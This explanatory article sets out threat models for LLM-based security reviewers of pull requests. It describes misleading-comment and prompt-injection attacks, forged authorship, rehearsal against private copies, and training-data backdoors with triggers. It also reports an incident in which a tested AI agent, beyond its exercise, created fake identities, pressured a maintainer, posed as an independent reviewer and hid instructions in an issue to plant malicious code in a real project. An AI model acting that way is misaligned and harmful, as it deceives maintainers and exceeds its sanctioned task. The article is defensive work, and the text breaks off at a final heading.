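# Threat models for language models that review code for security flaws

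## How language models review code, and what a threat model must state

Software teams usually have someone other than the author review a change before they merge it into a shared codebase. The author opens a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that holds the proposed code with a title, a description and a discussion. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of the reviewing. An LLM reviewer reads the change and reports whether it contains a security flaw, and in some projects its approval counts towards the merge. Anyone who wants to slip a flaw into the project therefore has a reason to deceive the model. A threat model is a written statement of who might try this, what they want, and what they can and cannot do. Without one, a team can't tell whether a reviewer that did well in a published test will do well in their own repository.

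### A flaw in three lines

Suppose a pull request adds this function to a web service written in C:

```c
int is_admin(const char *name) {
    struct user *u = find_user(name);
    return u->role == ADMIN;
}
```

The function `find_user` looks up an account by name. If no account has that name, it returns a null pointer, an address that points at nothing, and the next line crashes the program by trying to read from that address. Anyone who can send the service an unregistered name can take it down. The bug is therefore a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit to violate a security requirement. Here, the requirement is that the service stays up. Adding one line that returns 0 when `u` is null fixes the bug.

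Passing the original function as safe is a false negative, and still reporting a null pointer after the repair is a false alarm, which most papers call a "false positive". The literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) found that studies of LLM detection typically report recall and F1, sometimes with precision and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the reviewer flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R). On an ordinary test set, these metrics measure how well the reviewer performs when nobody is trying to fool it.

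Two older kinds of evidence, static analysis and proof-of-concept exploits, come up throughout the subject. Static analysis uses rule-based tools to examine code without running it. A rule such as "check a pointer that may be null before using it" would catch the third line above. A proof-of-concept exploit runs the code. Here it would be a short test that calls `is_admin` with an unregistered name and checks for the crash. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept such a test only if it triggers the violation on the vulnerable version and the developers' own fix blocks it, which guards against tests that fail for some unrelated reason.

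### From submission to merge

A person can request a review, or a rule can start one automatically. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) describes a repository rule that has Copilot, the company's AI assistant, review a pull request when somebody opens it. Administrators can also have Copilot review the pull request again at every push, or while it is still a draft.

The reviewing software then builds a prompt around the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. The prompt also includes much other text. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PR-Agent, an LLM review tool, includes the title, branch name and description, all of which the contributor writes. CodeRabbit, a similar product, includes the title, description and commit messages, according to the same paper. Some pipelines add the findings of a static analyser. Copilot also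 reads instructions from AGENTS.md at the root of the repository, a feature that GitHub (2026) announced in June.

Shahriar and colleagues put the consequence in a formula. Earlier work treated detection as a function from code to verdict. They write it as f(C, S), where S is the code, C is everything else in the prompt apart from a fixed output format, and the value is 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". They then hold S fixed and compare a reassuring context C⁺ with an alarming one C⁻. A model is susceptible if, over a set of code samples,

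Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0.

The null check in `is_admin` is missing whatever the pull request's title, so a gap between the two probabilities cannot come from the code. LLM applications in general share the underlying weakness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that instructions and data reach an LLM through the same channel. They compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes text that a user typed into a form.

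The model returns a verdict, often with a location and an explanation. For example, it might request changes because `u` may be null on line 3. Explanations are included because they help people fix their code, but a malicious contributor receives them too. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which coding agents tried to repair 100 correctly rejected patches. The agents succeeded in 8% of cases when given only the verdict and in 21% when also given an explanation.

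### Single calls, pipelines, agents and repository scans

The simplest LLM reviewer makes one call to one model. OpenVul, for example, is a small four-billion-parameter model with extra training in detecting security flaws. It takes in a function and returns an answer. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) attacked OpenVul and other detectors with misleading code comments.

A multi-step detector chains several model calls. Vul-RAG, another of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's targets, first searches a collection of past vulnerabilities for cases that resemble the submitted function, then judges the function with those cases in the prompt. In VulTrial, one model instance argues that the code is vulnerable, a second defends it, and a review board issues the verdict. The attacker's text passes through every step, so adding steps does not necessarily make a detector safer. In half of the successful attacks on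 Vul-RAG that they examined, the added comment removed the decisive past case from the search results, so the model never compared the code with it.

An agentic reviewer can also open files, run commands or post to the repository. Gong and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as their main reviewer and let it execute the submitted code before deciding. In one case it sent web requests to a file server to check that a repair worked. For `is_admin`, such a reviewer could write the crash test itself. Its tools determine what else it could do. *Security*, a documentation page for the open-source review bot Nominal Code, describes two modes: a reviewer that can only read and search files and clone repositories from approved hosts, and a "worker" that can run any command, modify files and push code. Both are agentic, but a successful attack on the worker does its owner far more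 harm.

A whole-repository scan examines existing code and needs no pull request. Shahriar and colleagues mention the 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found in the Firefox browser. Unlike in pull request review, the attacker is not waiting for approval and may get no reply to learn from, but the input includes any file that an earlier contributor got merged.

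### Advice and security gates

Some teams treat the model's verdict as advice, and a person decides whether to merge the code. Others use the model as a security gate, which is a check whose verdict can itself block or permit the merge.

GitHub Copilot can now both assess whether a pull request is ready to approve and approve it. Every review includes the assessment, which has no effect on the merge rules. Administrators can separately allow Copilot to submit an approval that counts towards the number the repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that this option is in public preview and off by default, that administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, and that new commits cancel earlier approvals. If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's could be the only one a change receives before it is merged.

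If the model misses the null pointer in `is_admin` and its verdict is only advice, a human still has to approve the change, and may spot the problem or may approve it after only a glance at the assessment. If the verdict alone decides whether the change merges, the flawed code is merged. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) studies the second arrangement, a pass/fail checkpoint in the automated build process with no human review. Its threat model excludes human reviewers and combinations with conventional analysis tools, so a team that has either cannot assume the paper's failure rates apply to its own setup.

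### The four parts of a threat model

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), a study of manipulated pull-request text, concludes that teams should treat LLM code review as a security-critical component. In practice, that begins with writing down the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and limits.

Vassilev and colleagues supply the standard vocabulary for three of them. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage separates attacks that deceive a finished model from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with what the model learns from. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and perhaps see outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For generative models, the capabilities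 are control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources that the model takes in while running. Somebody who opens a pull request on a public project usually has the last two, because they write part of the prompt and can often see the reviewer's answer.

NIST's scheme has no separate heading for limits on the attacker, but a threat model for code review needs one. A submitter can always get `is_admin` approved by adding the null check, which repairs the flaw. A change counts as an attack only if the flaw survives, so the threat model must state what has to remain true of the code afterwards. It must also state how many attempts the attacker gets. Three studies specify the four parts of a threat model as follows.

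| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Capabilities | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Turn "vulnerable" into "benign" | No weights or internal state; sees the explanation after each query | Reads and writes the repository; queries a local copy of the detector | Only comments may change during the attack; code compiles, passes its tests and keeps a reachable null-pointer flaw |
| Sun and colleagues | Get already flagged code past the scan | Three cases: full access; no access to internals; weights but little computing power | Renames identifiers; adds comments, inactive preprocessor text or code that never runs | Edits must preserve valid syntax and leave the flaw in the source; the authors check compilation on a subset |
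| Gong and colleagues | Win approval for exploitable code | Verdict, location and explanation, plus a working exploit for the original flaw | Revises the code; in some tests also the pull-request text and replies | Five review rounds; an exploit must work on the approved version |

These studies assume different adversaries. The attacker in *ALIBI* runs the detector locally, and so faces no rate limit or abuse detection. A contributor without a local copy must make each attempt against the live reviewer, perhaps in a public discussion where a maintainer may notice the same function being submitted repeatedly. Before quoting a result from any of these studies, a deployer should check whether the study's row describes an attacker they could plausibly face.

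### Three things an attacker may want

All three studies in the table concern a wrong verdict, usually a false negative. NIST calls this an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes the system produce the output they want. An outsider who can comment on someone else's pull request might instead try to cause a false positive, to get a sound security fix rejected.

Other attackers may want to exploit the reviewer's access, regardless of its verdict. An agentic reviewer holds credentials, such as tokens for the hosting service and keys for the model provider, and may have permission to make changes. Prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the reviewed material as an instruction, could let an attacker use that access. According to Nominal Code, a successful injection against its full-access worker could lead to arbitrary code execution and unauthorised changes to the repository.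 In NIST's terms, stealing the credentials is a privacy compromise, while pushing unwanted code through the agent is again an integrity violation. A single-call reviewer with no tools and no secrets in its prompt gives an attacker much less to steal, even if it is easy to fool.

The remaining goal is to flood or block review, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a threat model for models that write code, as inputs that cause failures or endless loops. An attacker can target review more simply by opening many pull requests, since each review costs money. On the 33 cases where Gong and colleagues compared defences, ordinary review cost $12 in total, about 36 cents a case, while a stricter prompt that made the reviewer look for the root cause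 cost $52, or about $1.58 a case. Copilot can now review very large pull requests and ones that bots open. For the bots' pull requests, GitHub (2026) bills the organisation directly if it has enabled the relevant policy. Nominal Code caps the size of incoming requests and of each model response, but by default it doesn't limit how many steps the agent takes. It handles simultaneous requests for the same pull request one at a time, but this doesn't limit reviews when an attacker opens many separate pull requests.

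A deployment needs to address each of the attacker's goals, since a defence against one may not stop the others. For example, removing the reviewer's write access protects the repository from a hijacked agent, but it doesn't make the null pointer in `is_admin` any harder to hide.

### Detection-time integrity and attack success rate

A deployed reviewer has detection-time integrity if a submitter cannot make it pass vulnerable code by manipulating what it reads during review. The phrase does not appear to be an established term. Sun and colleagues use it without a formal definition, and NIST's terms "evasion" and "integrity violation" are more useful for finding related work. The property still deserves a name because it is separate from accuracy. A reviewer could resist every manipulation and still miss most vulnerable code. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flagged only 22.4%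 of vulnerable functions even when the code was unmodified.

The usual measure of manipulation is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the wanted verdict:

attack success rate = S / N,

where S is the number of successes and N the number of cases counted. Both letters vary between studies, and N causes the most confusion. Sun and colleagues count only the vulnerabilities that the model caught before the attack. By that count at least one of their attacks defeated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 99.4% of cases. Measured against all 5,000 functions in the benchmark, the same attacks lowered the share it caught by 22.3 percentage points, since it had caught so little to begin with. The first figure describes how fragile a correct detection is, and the second how much protection the attack removes.

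Wu and Nita-Rotaru also count only flaws that the detector caught in the unmodified code, which were between 105 and 115 of their 125, depending on the detector. Gong and colleagues divide by all 159 of their cases, so a flaw the reviewer would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attacker. Ten of the 33 successes of their main attack came in the first round, before the attacker had any feedback. Their definition of success is stricter, though, because the reviewer must approve the code and an exploit must work on it.

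Two studies report very different success rates for the comment attack introduced in *ALIBI*. *ALIBI* reports more than 90% against all four detectors it tested, while Gong and colleagues tried the method on their own benchmark and succeeded in 2 of 159 cases (1.3%). The choice of denominator explains very little of this gap. Against OpenVul, the attack flipped 112 of the 115 flaws the detector had caught (97.4%), and dividing by all 125 flaws would still give 89.6%. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the studies. Gong and colleagues used newer models as reviewers, let them run the code, covered a wider range of flaws and allowed fewer attempts. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered most.

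## Listing what the attacker can change and see

Attackers differ in what they can edit, such as comments or code, and in whether they can test their edits on a private copy of the reviewer or on the live one. A deployer can work out which kind of attacker a project faces by making two lists. The first records everything that influences the reviewer's verdict and who can write it. The second records what each of those people can learn about the reviewer's answers.

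An analyst can start the list of what the attacker can change by logging one complete prompt for an ordinary pull request, since product documentation may leave fields out, and recording who could have supplied each part. The list also includes anything that affects the verdict without appearing in the prompt, such as the model itself and the build system's settings. To list what the attacker can see, the analyst can open a test pull request from an account at each permission level and record what that account can see afterwards.

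### What can be changed

The table lists things that strangers can usually write first and things that only a trusted party can write last. "Operator" means the person or team who runs the reviewer, and "model supplier" means the company or project that trained the model.

| What can be changed | Who can normally write it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Strangers on a public project, staff on a private one | Does the reviewer fetch linked issues? |
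| Pull-request text (title, description, branch name, replies) | Anyone who can open a pull request, including strangers on a public project | Which of these fields enter the prompt? |
| Code comments | The same people, plus dependency authors if the project copies in their source | Does the reviewer strip comments first? |
| Executable code | The same people as for comments | Does the reviewer see whole files or only the diff? |
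| Claimed author identity | Anyone who can make a commit, unless the project requires signatures | Does the prompt show the commit's author field or the logged-in account? |
| Dependencies | Dependency authors write the contents, contributors propose versions, maintainers accept them | Does the reviewer open the dependency's source? |
| Repository instruction files | Contributors propose edits, maintainers merge them | Which branch's copy does the reviewer load? |
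| Pipeline settings | Contributors propose edits to files, maintainers and operators control the rest | Which version runs on a pull request? |
| Model weights | The model supplier, or an operator who hosts or retrains the model | Who can replace the model? |

A compromised coding agent can write whatever the developer running it can, so it belongs in every row that lists that developer. Wu and Nita-Rotaru describe several ways an agent can be compromised: somebody may have built it to be malicious, it may have loaded a malicious add-on, or a user or repository contributor may have given it malicious instructions. In the last two cases, the developer may not know that anything is wrong.

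An attacker who can propose a change to a repository file can't necessarily put it into effect. A stranger on GitHub can edit AGENTS.md or a build script in a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository, and submit the edit in a pull request. Before the merge, the edit matters only if the software loads the submitter's copy of the file. SafeDep's *Malicious Pull Requests* (2026), a security company's survey of attacks on projects that use GitHub's build service, treats the build scripts on the main branch as trusted. Under the `pull_request_target` setting, GitHub runs those scripts and ignores the fork's edited versions. Under the ordinary `pull_request` setting, GitHub runs the edited scripts, but by default it gives a fork's pull request a read-only token and no secrets. Instruction files need a separate check, because a reviewer that loads AGENTS.md from the submitter's branch lets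 a stranger write part of its instructions.

Strangers can sometimes reach trusted parts of a project indirectly. In May 2026, according to SafeDep, somebody opened a pull request from a fork against TanStack Router, a JavaScript library. An automated job ran the submitted code and saved files to a cache that the project's release process also used. The release process, which the stranger had no permission to edit, later executed those files. A deployer should look for caches and other storage that untrusted and trusted jobs share, and add them to the list.

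Some text that an attacker can write never reaches the model. When choosing detectors to attack, Wu and Nita-Rotaru had to leave out VulWeaver and LLMDFA because neither passes source comments to its language model. For reviewers like these, the comments row is empty for every attacker.

The list should also group powers by the person who holds them. Someone who opens a pull request normally controls its code, description and replies, and the combination can be much stronger than any one of them. The attacker in Gong and colleagues' tests succeeded in 33 of 159 cases by revising code alone, and in 70 when it could also edit the pull-request text and reply to the reviewer.

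### What can be seen

| What can be seen | How an attacker might come to see it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Results go to a private dashboard, or the attacker's code arrives through a dependency |
| The verdict | The reviewer approves or requests changes on the pull request |
| The flagged location | The reviewer comments on a particular line |
| The explanation | The review says why the line is a problem |
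| The full reasoning | The tool publishes the model's intermediate steps, or the attacker can read the logs |
| Unlimited queries to a private copy | The attacker installs or buys the same reviewer |
| The weights | The supplier publishes the model, or somebody steals it |

The order matters because the attacker learns more about what to change next with each addition. Gong and colleagues' attacker succeeded 19 times when it saw only the verdict and 33 times when it also saw the location and explanation. The weights come last because an attacker who has them can calculate how a small edit would shift the probability of each verdict, without needing trial and error.

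Hiding all of the reviewer's output from an attacker is harder than it looks. If the reviewer is a security gate, the attacker learns that their code passed when it is merged. On a public project, a stranger can also read the reviewer's comments on other people's pull requests and learn what it tends to catch before submitting anything.

### Rehearsal copies

An outsider can download an open-source reviewer such as Nominal Code or subscribe to a commercial one. This gives them a reviewer that should behave much like the target's and that the target's maintainers can't monitor. They can test drafts on it in a private repository and submit only the successful one to the real project, where it looks like a first attempt. Defences that rely on noticing repeated submissions can't detect this testing.

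Rehearsing an attack doesn't cost much. Gong and colleagues spent $421, or about $2.65 a case, running their main attack on all 159 cases against a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 5.

The attacker doesn't need the weights either. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked four detectors and assumed that nobody limits or monitors the attacker's queries. That assumption is more likely to hold for OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, which are small enough for an attacker to run on their own hardware, than for Vul-RAG and VulTrial. Those two are published programs that an attacker can run privately, but they send their prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, so OpenAI could limit or investigate the queries.

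A rehearsal is more useful the more closely the copy matches the target. An outsider can copy the part of the configuration that is in a public AGENTS.md file, but not a private system prompt or an in-house static analyser. Even an exact copy may give a different answer on another run, because language models' outputs vary. These differences make a rehearsed attack less certain to work, but the attacker can rehearse against several configurations and keep a draft that passes them all. Whoever writes the second list should assume that the attacker has a private copy, unless both the tool and its configuration are unavailable outside the organisation.

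### Placing four studies from 2026

The lists make it easier to see what a published result covers. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested misleading comments on eight models and found no statistically significant effect.

| Study | Can change | Can see | Knows beforehand | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Comments only | Nothing | That an LLM reviews the code, but not which one | Comments fixed in advance |
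| Shahriar and colleagues | Pull-request text, commit message and claimed author, around fixed vulnerable code | Nothing | Neither the model nor its system prompt | Forged text fixed in advance |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Comments, after writing the vulnerable function | Explanation or full reasoning, from a private copy | Which detector to query, but not its internals | Up to 61 queries per function |
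| Gong and colleagues | Code, and in some tests pull-request text and replies | Verdict, location and explanation | A working exploit for the original flaw | Five review rounds |

Wu and Nita-Rotaru's published algorithm uses up to 61 queries. The attacker submits the bare function once, tries ten styles of comment, then refines all ten for up to five rounds.

Thornton assumes that the attacker never sees the reviewer's verdict, and describes three attackers: a disgruntled developer, a compromised dependency, and a supplier of library code that the project has copied into its own repository. The assumption suits the second and third, because the author of a library rarely sees how the projects that use it review it. It suits the developer badly, since developers normally read the reviews of their own changes. Shahriar and colleagues make the same assumption, so their result is a conservative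 estimate of the threat to any project whose reviewer posts in public, where a real attacker could also use the verdicts.

**Comments only.** Thornton limits the attacker to changing comments, as do Wu and Nita-Rotaru, in order to measure one channel at a time. This is sensible for an experiment, but ordinary contributors can also change code, so the limit leaves out most of what a submitter can do. Comments in a dependency may also never reach the reviewer. The diff for a dependency update often contains only a new version number and some checksums, so a reviewer that reads only the diff won't see the library's comments or code unless the project stores a copy of the source.

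Thornton also excludes blatant comments, such as a direct order to ignore previous instructions, because a human reviewer would catch them before the code reached the AI. In many deployments, however, the AI reads the code first. SafeDep notes that when an outsider opens a pull request on GitHub, checks from installed apps start immediately, while the project's own build jobs may wait for a maintainer's approval. An LLM reviewer installed as an app can therefore read the outsider's text before any human reviewer does.

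**Forged identity.** Shahriar and colleagues assume an attacker who has commit access to the repository and puts a respected maintainer's name on the commit. Git accepts any name and email address that the committer types. A cryptographic signature would expose the forgery, but Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which 95.4% of users did not sign their commits, so the attack is plausible. Forging a name also doesn't require commit access. SafeDep lists unsigned author names, along with titles, branch names and commit messages, among the things a stranger controls in a pull request from a fork.

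It is less clear that the forged name would reach the model. Shahriar and colleagues do not include the commit author among the fields they report for PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, but they added it to a scanner they simulated. If a reviewer shows the model the logged-in account, or no author at all, the attacker cannot use a forged name but can still use the title, description and commit message.

Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a working exploit. This is reasonable for someone who plants a flaw on purpose, since they probably know how to trigger it. It would overstate what an attacker can do if they are only guessing that some code is vulnerable.

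Gong and colleagues also needed an AI model that would play the attacker. They applied to Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes for security researchers, then used Claude Sonnet 5 because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had usually refused the role in preliminary tests. When Claude refused, they started a new session and did not count the refusal as a round. A criminal using a commercial model might lose more time to refusals or have an account closed, but could avoid the provider's controls by running an open-weight model or writing the revisions by hand.

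### Access changes over time: XZ Utils

All four studies give the attacker a fixed set of powers, but the XZ Utils case shows how an attacker can acquire more. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. During 2022 several other accounts with little history complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Many investigators think the attacker behind Jia Tan also ran these accounts. By the end of that year Jia Tan could commit code directly, and in 2023 began publishing releases.

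Of the items on the first list, Jia Tan could at first write patches and messages, as any stranger could, and within about 18 months had a maintainer's access to code, instruction files and releases. Jia Tan also influenced how XZ was tested. The backdoor relied on a feature that Jia Tan had, in 2023, asked Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software, to turn off in XZ's test builds.

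The malicious releases appeared in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing slow remote logins on a test machine, and disclosed it on 29 March. The attacker hid most of the harmful code in binary test files in the repository, but included the build script that activated it only in the downloadable release archive. A reviewer reading every pull request would have seen some odd test data but not the build script.

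No LLM reviewer was involved, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have caught the test files, but the case does show that a threat model written for a newcomer becomes inaccurate when the newcomer is promoted. A deployer should fill in the first list twice for outside contributors, once for the access they have when they arrive and once for the most access the project might eventually give them, and revisit it whenever someone's permissions change. If a maintainer can publish a release containing files that nobody reviewed, a better reviewer won't stop an attack that uses those files.

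### AI agents as attackers

Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. AI agents could carry out parts of such a campaign with much less human effort. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the open internet. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

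The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours and that the pull request included a working bug fix alongside the hidden code. The hidden code was designed not to run in automated build systems, where someone might have noticed it. After a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent rewrote the branch's history and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also put instructions to AI coding tools in an issue, hidden from people reading the page.

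One attacker wrote code, pull-request text, replies and issue text, under more than one name. Under a threat model that assumes each account is a separate person, the second account's endorsement would have counted as independent evidence. AISI also found that an agent left public notes about accounts and files that later agents discovered and reused, so a limit on attempts per account may not limit the attacker.

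AISI had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Of 122 runs across seven models, 10 involved unsanctioned actions, and most of those actions came from one sustained effort. The agent was trying to persuade a human, so the incident doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed against an LLM reviewer. It does make it reasonable to assume that an attacker with a capable model will be persistent and use multiple identities.

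SafeDep attributes a real-world campaign of 16 pull requests to an autonomous agent known as hackerbot-claw. The campaign began in late February 2026 and targeted nine repositories in four days, including Microsoft and Datadog projects. SafeDep's survey covers attacks on build systems, which don't require a reviewer's approval, but the campaign shows that an agent can open hostile pull requests on many projects at once.

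### A public library open to strangers

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small C library on GitHub. They installed an open-source LLM reviewer as a GitHub app, connected to a commercial model. The reviewer reads the diff, the pull request's title and description, any linked issue, and AGENTS.md from the main branch. It publicly posts its verdict, the relevant line and an explanation. The project requires one approval, which the reviewer can give.

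The first list includes the issue, the pull-request text, the comments and the code, all of which a stranger can write without anybody's permission. The stranger can also forge the commit's author, but this reviewer doesn't show that field to the model. A stranger can propose changes to dependencies and to AGENTS.md, and here the reviewer's approval could be enough to merge them. The reviewer reads AGENTS.md from the main branch, so a pull request can't change the instructions for its own review. But if the reviewer approves a pull request that weakens those instructions, every later review will use the weakened version. The maintainers should require human approval for changes to that file and to the build scripts. The stranger can't change the model's weights.

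The second list covers what the stranger can see, which includes the verdict, location and explanation, along with every earlier public review. The stranger can also build a close copy of the review system to practice attacks on, because the tool is open source, the model is for sale and the instructions are public.

None of the four studies tests an attacker like this one, who can revise both code and text and rehearse for as long as they can pay, so the volunteers can't treat any of the published success rates as a maximum. This attacker would aim at the two approvals that the volunteers don't give themselves, one for code and one for instructions.

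### A company repository with authenticated staff

Now suppose a company keeps its code private, makes staff sign in with company accounts, and requires signed commits. One real in-house reviewer is used at Datadog, a monitoring company that handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes how it gives the model the diff and details such as the author and the type of repository. The reviewer's verdicts go to internal dashboards, and security engineers receive an alert when it flags something.

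In such a company, strangers can't change most of the items on the first list, though they may still supply issue text if staff paste customers' bug reports into the tracker. Employees can write code, comments and pull-request text, but can't easily claim to be somebody else. An attacker who steals an employee's account gets that employee's name, history and permissions, and a signature may not help if the signing key was on the machine from which the account was stolen. Lamb and colleagues describe a breach of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects use in their builds. The attacker used a stolen access token and disguised the malicious commit as the work of a well-known dependency-updating bot. Authentication shows which account made a change, but not who controlled the account. A compromised coding agent raises the same problem, since it submits code under the developer's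 real name.

Employees also choose how large a change is and how to spread it across files. Datadog's reviewer splits large diffs into chunks, judges each one separately and keeps the most severe verdict. Lamb and colleagues introduced this because accuracy fell on large changes. But two pieces of code that are dangerous only in combination might end up in different chunks, where each looks harmless. A deployer whose reviewer also splits diffs should put the size and layout of the diff on the list of what the attacker can change.

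An employee may or may not see the results, depending on where the reviewer sends them. If the reviewer comments on the pull request, the employee gets an explanation and can revise the code, as Gong and colleagues' attacker did. If the verdict goes only to the security team, the employee may see nothing until an engineer asks about the change. A dependency author normally sees nothing in either case, so Thornton's attacker is a reasonable model of that author when the company stores copies of library source.

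An attacker may still be able to rehearse when the code is private. Datadog now offers its detection to some customers as a preview, so an outsider could buy access to something similar, though perhaps without the company's own instructions and exclusions. Those exclusions also belong on the list of what the attacker can see. Lamb and colleagues reduced false alarms partly by excluding patterns they considered safe, including demonstration environments. Knowing which code the reviewer ignores would help an employee who wanted to attack, even without access to its verdicts.

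Operators need a separate entry in the list, because someone who can edit the prompt, read the full reasoning in the logs and add an exclusion doesn't need to deceive the model. The company has to rely on other controls against such a person, such as requiring a second operator to approve changes to the reviewer's configuration.

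## Separating deception at review time from poisoning of the model

An attacker who wants the model to approve `is_admin` with its null pointer bug intact can manipulate either the submission or the model itself. Manipulating the submission includes adding misleading comments, forging names and revising the code. An attacker who can alter the training data could instead train the model to approve any vulnerable code that contains a chosen marker, then open a pull request containing that marker. Both attacks produce the same false negative, but a deployer has to look for them in different places and fix them in different ways.

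### Inputs and weights

Shahriar and colleagues' formula f(C, S) treats the model as fixed. Adding the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, gives

verdict = f_θ(C, S),

where θ stands for the weights, S for the code, C for the rest of the prompt, and a verdict of 1 means "vulnerable". A review-time attack changes C or S and leaves θ alone. Poisoning replaces θ with different weights, θ′.

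*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) sets out how this happens in training. The attacker picks a trigger t and a function g(x, t) that adds the trigger to an input x. The developer then unknowingly trains on D_clean ∪ D_poison, the good examples plus the attacker's. For a vulnerability detector, a poisoned example is a vulnerable function that contains the trigger and has the label "safe". The new weights hold a backdoor if the model behaves normally on ordinary submissions, but

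f_θ′(g(x, t)) = 0

when x is vulnerable. Until somebody submits the trigger, the reviewer looks healthy.

### Defining detection-time integrity

The same notation allows an exact definition of detection-time integrity. Let x = (C, S) be a vulnerable submission. Let A(x) be the set of versions that the attacker could submit instead, given the powers and limits in the threat model, and in which the flaw survives. A reviewer has detection-time integrity over a set of submissions X if

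f_θ(x) = 1 ⟹ f_θ(x′) = 1, for every x in X and every x′ in A(x).

A reviewer has integrity if, whenever it catches the flaw in the plain submission, it also catches it in every version in A(x), the set of versions the attacker could make. The condition doesn't cover flaws that the reviewer would have missed anyway. Whether it holds depends on A(x), so a reviewer could have integrity against someone who can edit only comments but lack it against someone who can also rewrite the code.

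Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a practical version needs probabilities:

Pr[f_θ(x′) = 0] ≤ Pr[f_θ(x) = 0] + ε,

where ε is the increase in misses that the deployer will tolerate. This limits a single attempt, and an attacker may make many. If each attempt had a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one approval. Real attempts aren't independent, but a deployer who sets ε should still set a number of attempts with it.

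A rule that the verdict must never change when the comments change would be simpler but too strict, because comments are sometimes true and useful. Suppose a comment above `is_admin` says that every caller has already rejected unregistered names. If the comment is true, the null pointer can't occur in this program, and a reviewer that opens the callers and confirms the claim is right to pass the function. A comment can also reveal a danger, for example by mentioning that `name` comes straight from a public login form. Wu and Nita-Rotaru don't consider removing all comments a viable defence, because earlier studies found that comments improve detection. They propose instead that a claim nobody can verify should not overturn evidence of a vulnerability.

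The definition above fits that principle. It forbids a change from "vulnerable" to "safe" only while the flaw is still there, so the reviewer can otherwise learn from comments. However, a reviewer that flags everything would also satisfy the definition, so satisfying it means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported too.

### How the two attacks differ in practice

| | Deception at review time | Poisoning of the model |
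|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone who can write something the reviewer reads | Anyone who can place examples in the training data, or who supplies or replaces the model |
| When | During a review | Before deployment or at a later retraining, followed by a submission with the trigger |
| Reviews affected | Those that read the manipulated material | Any review of code with the trigger, for every user of that model |
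| How long it lasts | Usually one pull request | Until somebody replaces the weights, though further training may weaken it |
| Evidence left | The submission and the reviewer's logs | Poisoned examples, if the developer kept the training data, and the trigger in submitted code |
| Repair | Remove the manipulated material and review again | Return to trusted weights or retrain without the poison, then review again whatever the model approved |

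The distinction between affecting one review and affecting many is less sharp than in the table. Wu and Nita-Rotaru point out that a project discards the pull-request text after a merge but keeps the code comments. A false comment that deceived the reviewer before the merge could therefore deceive it again when somebody later scans the whole repository. The comment doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting it still fixes the problem.

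Poisoning also needs a review-time step, because someone has to deliver the trigger. A backdoored reviewer therefore fails the definition of detection-time integrity whenever A(x) includes an edit that adds the trigger. The two threats are still worth separating because results from testing θ don't carry over to θ′. A reviewer may resist every manipulation in a test suite, but the next version of its model may approve any code that contains a trigger function name.

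Investigators will often have only part of the evidence. A project that rents a commercial model can read its own pull requests and logs, but can't inspect the training data or the weights. Even a developer with the full dataset may not find the poisoned samples. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which tested models that describe code in words, found that backdoors still worked when poisoned samples made up less than 0.01% of the training data. At those rates, a widely used screening method that looks for statistical outliers detected none of the poisoned samples.

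### Experiments on poisoned vulnerability detectors

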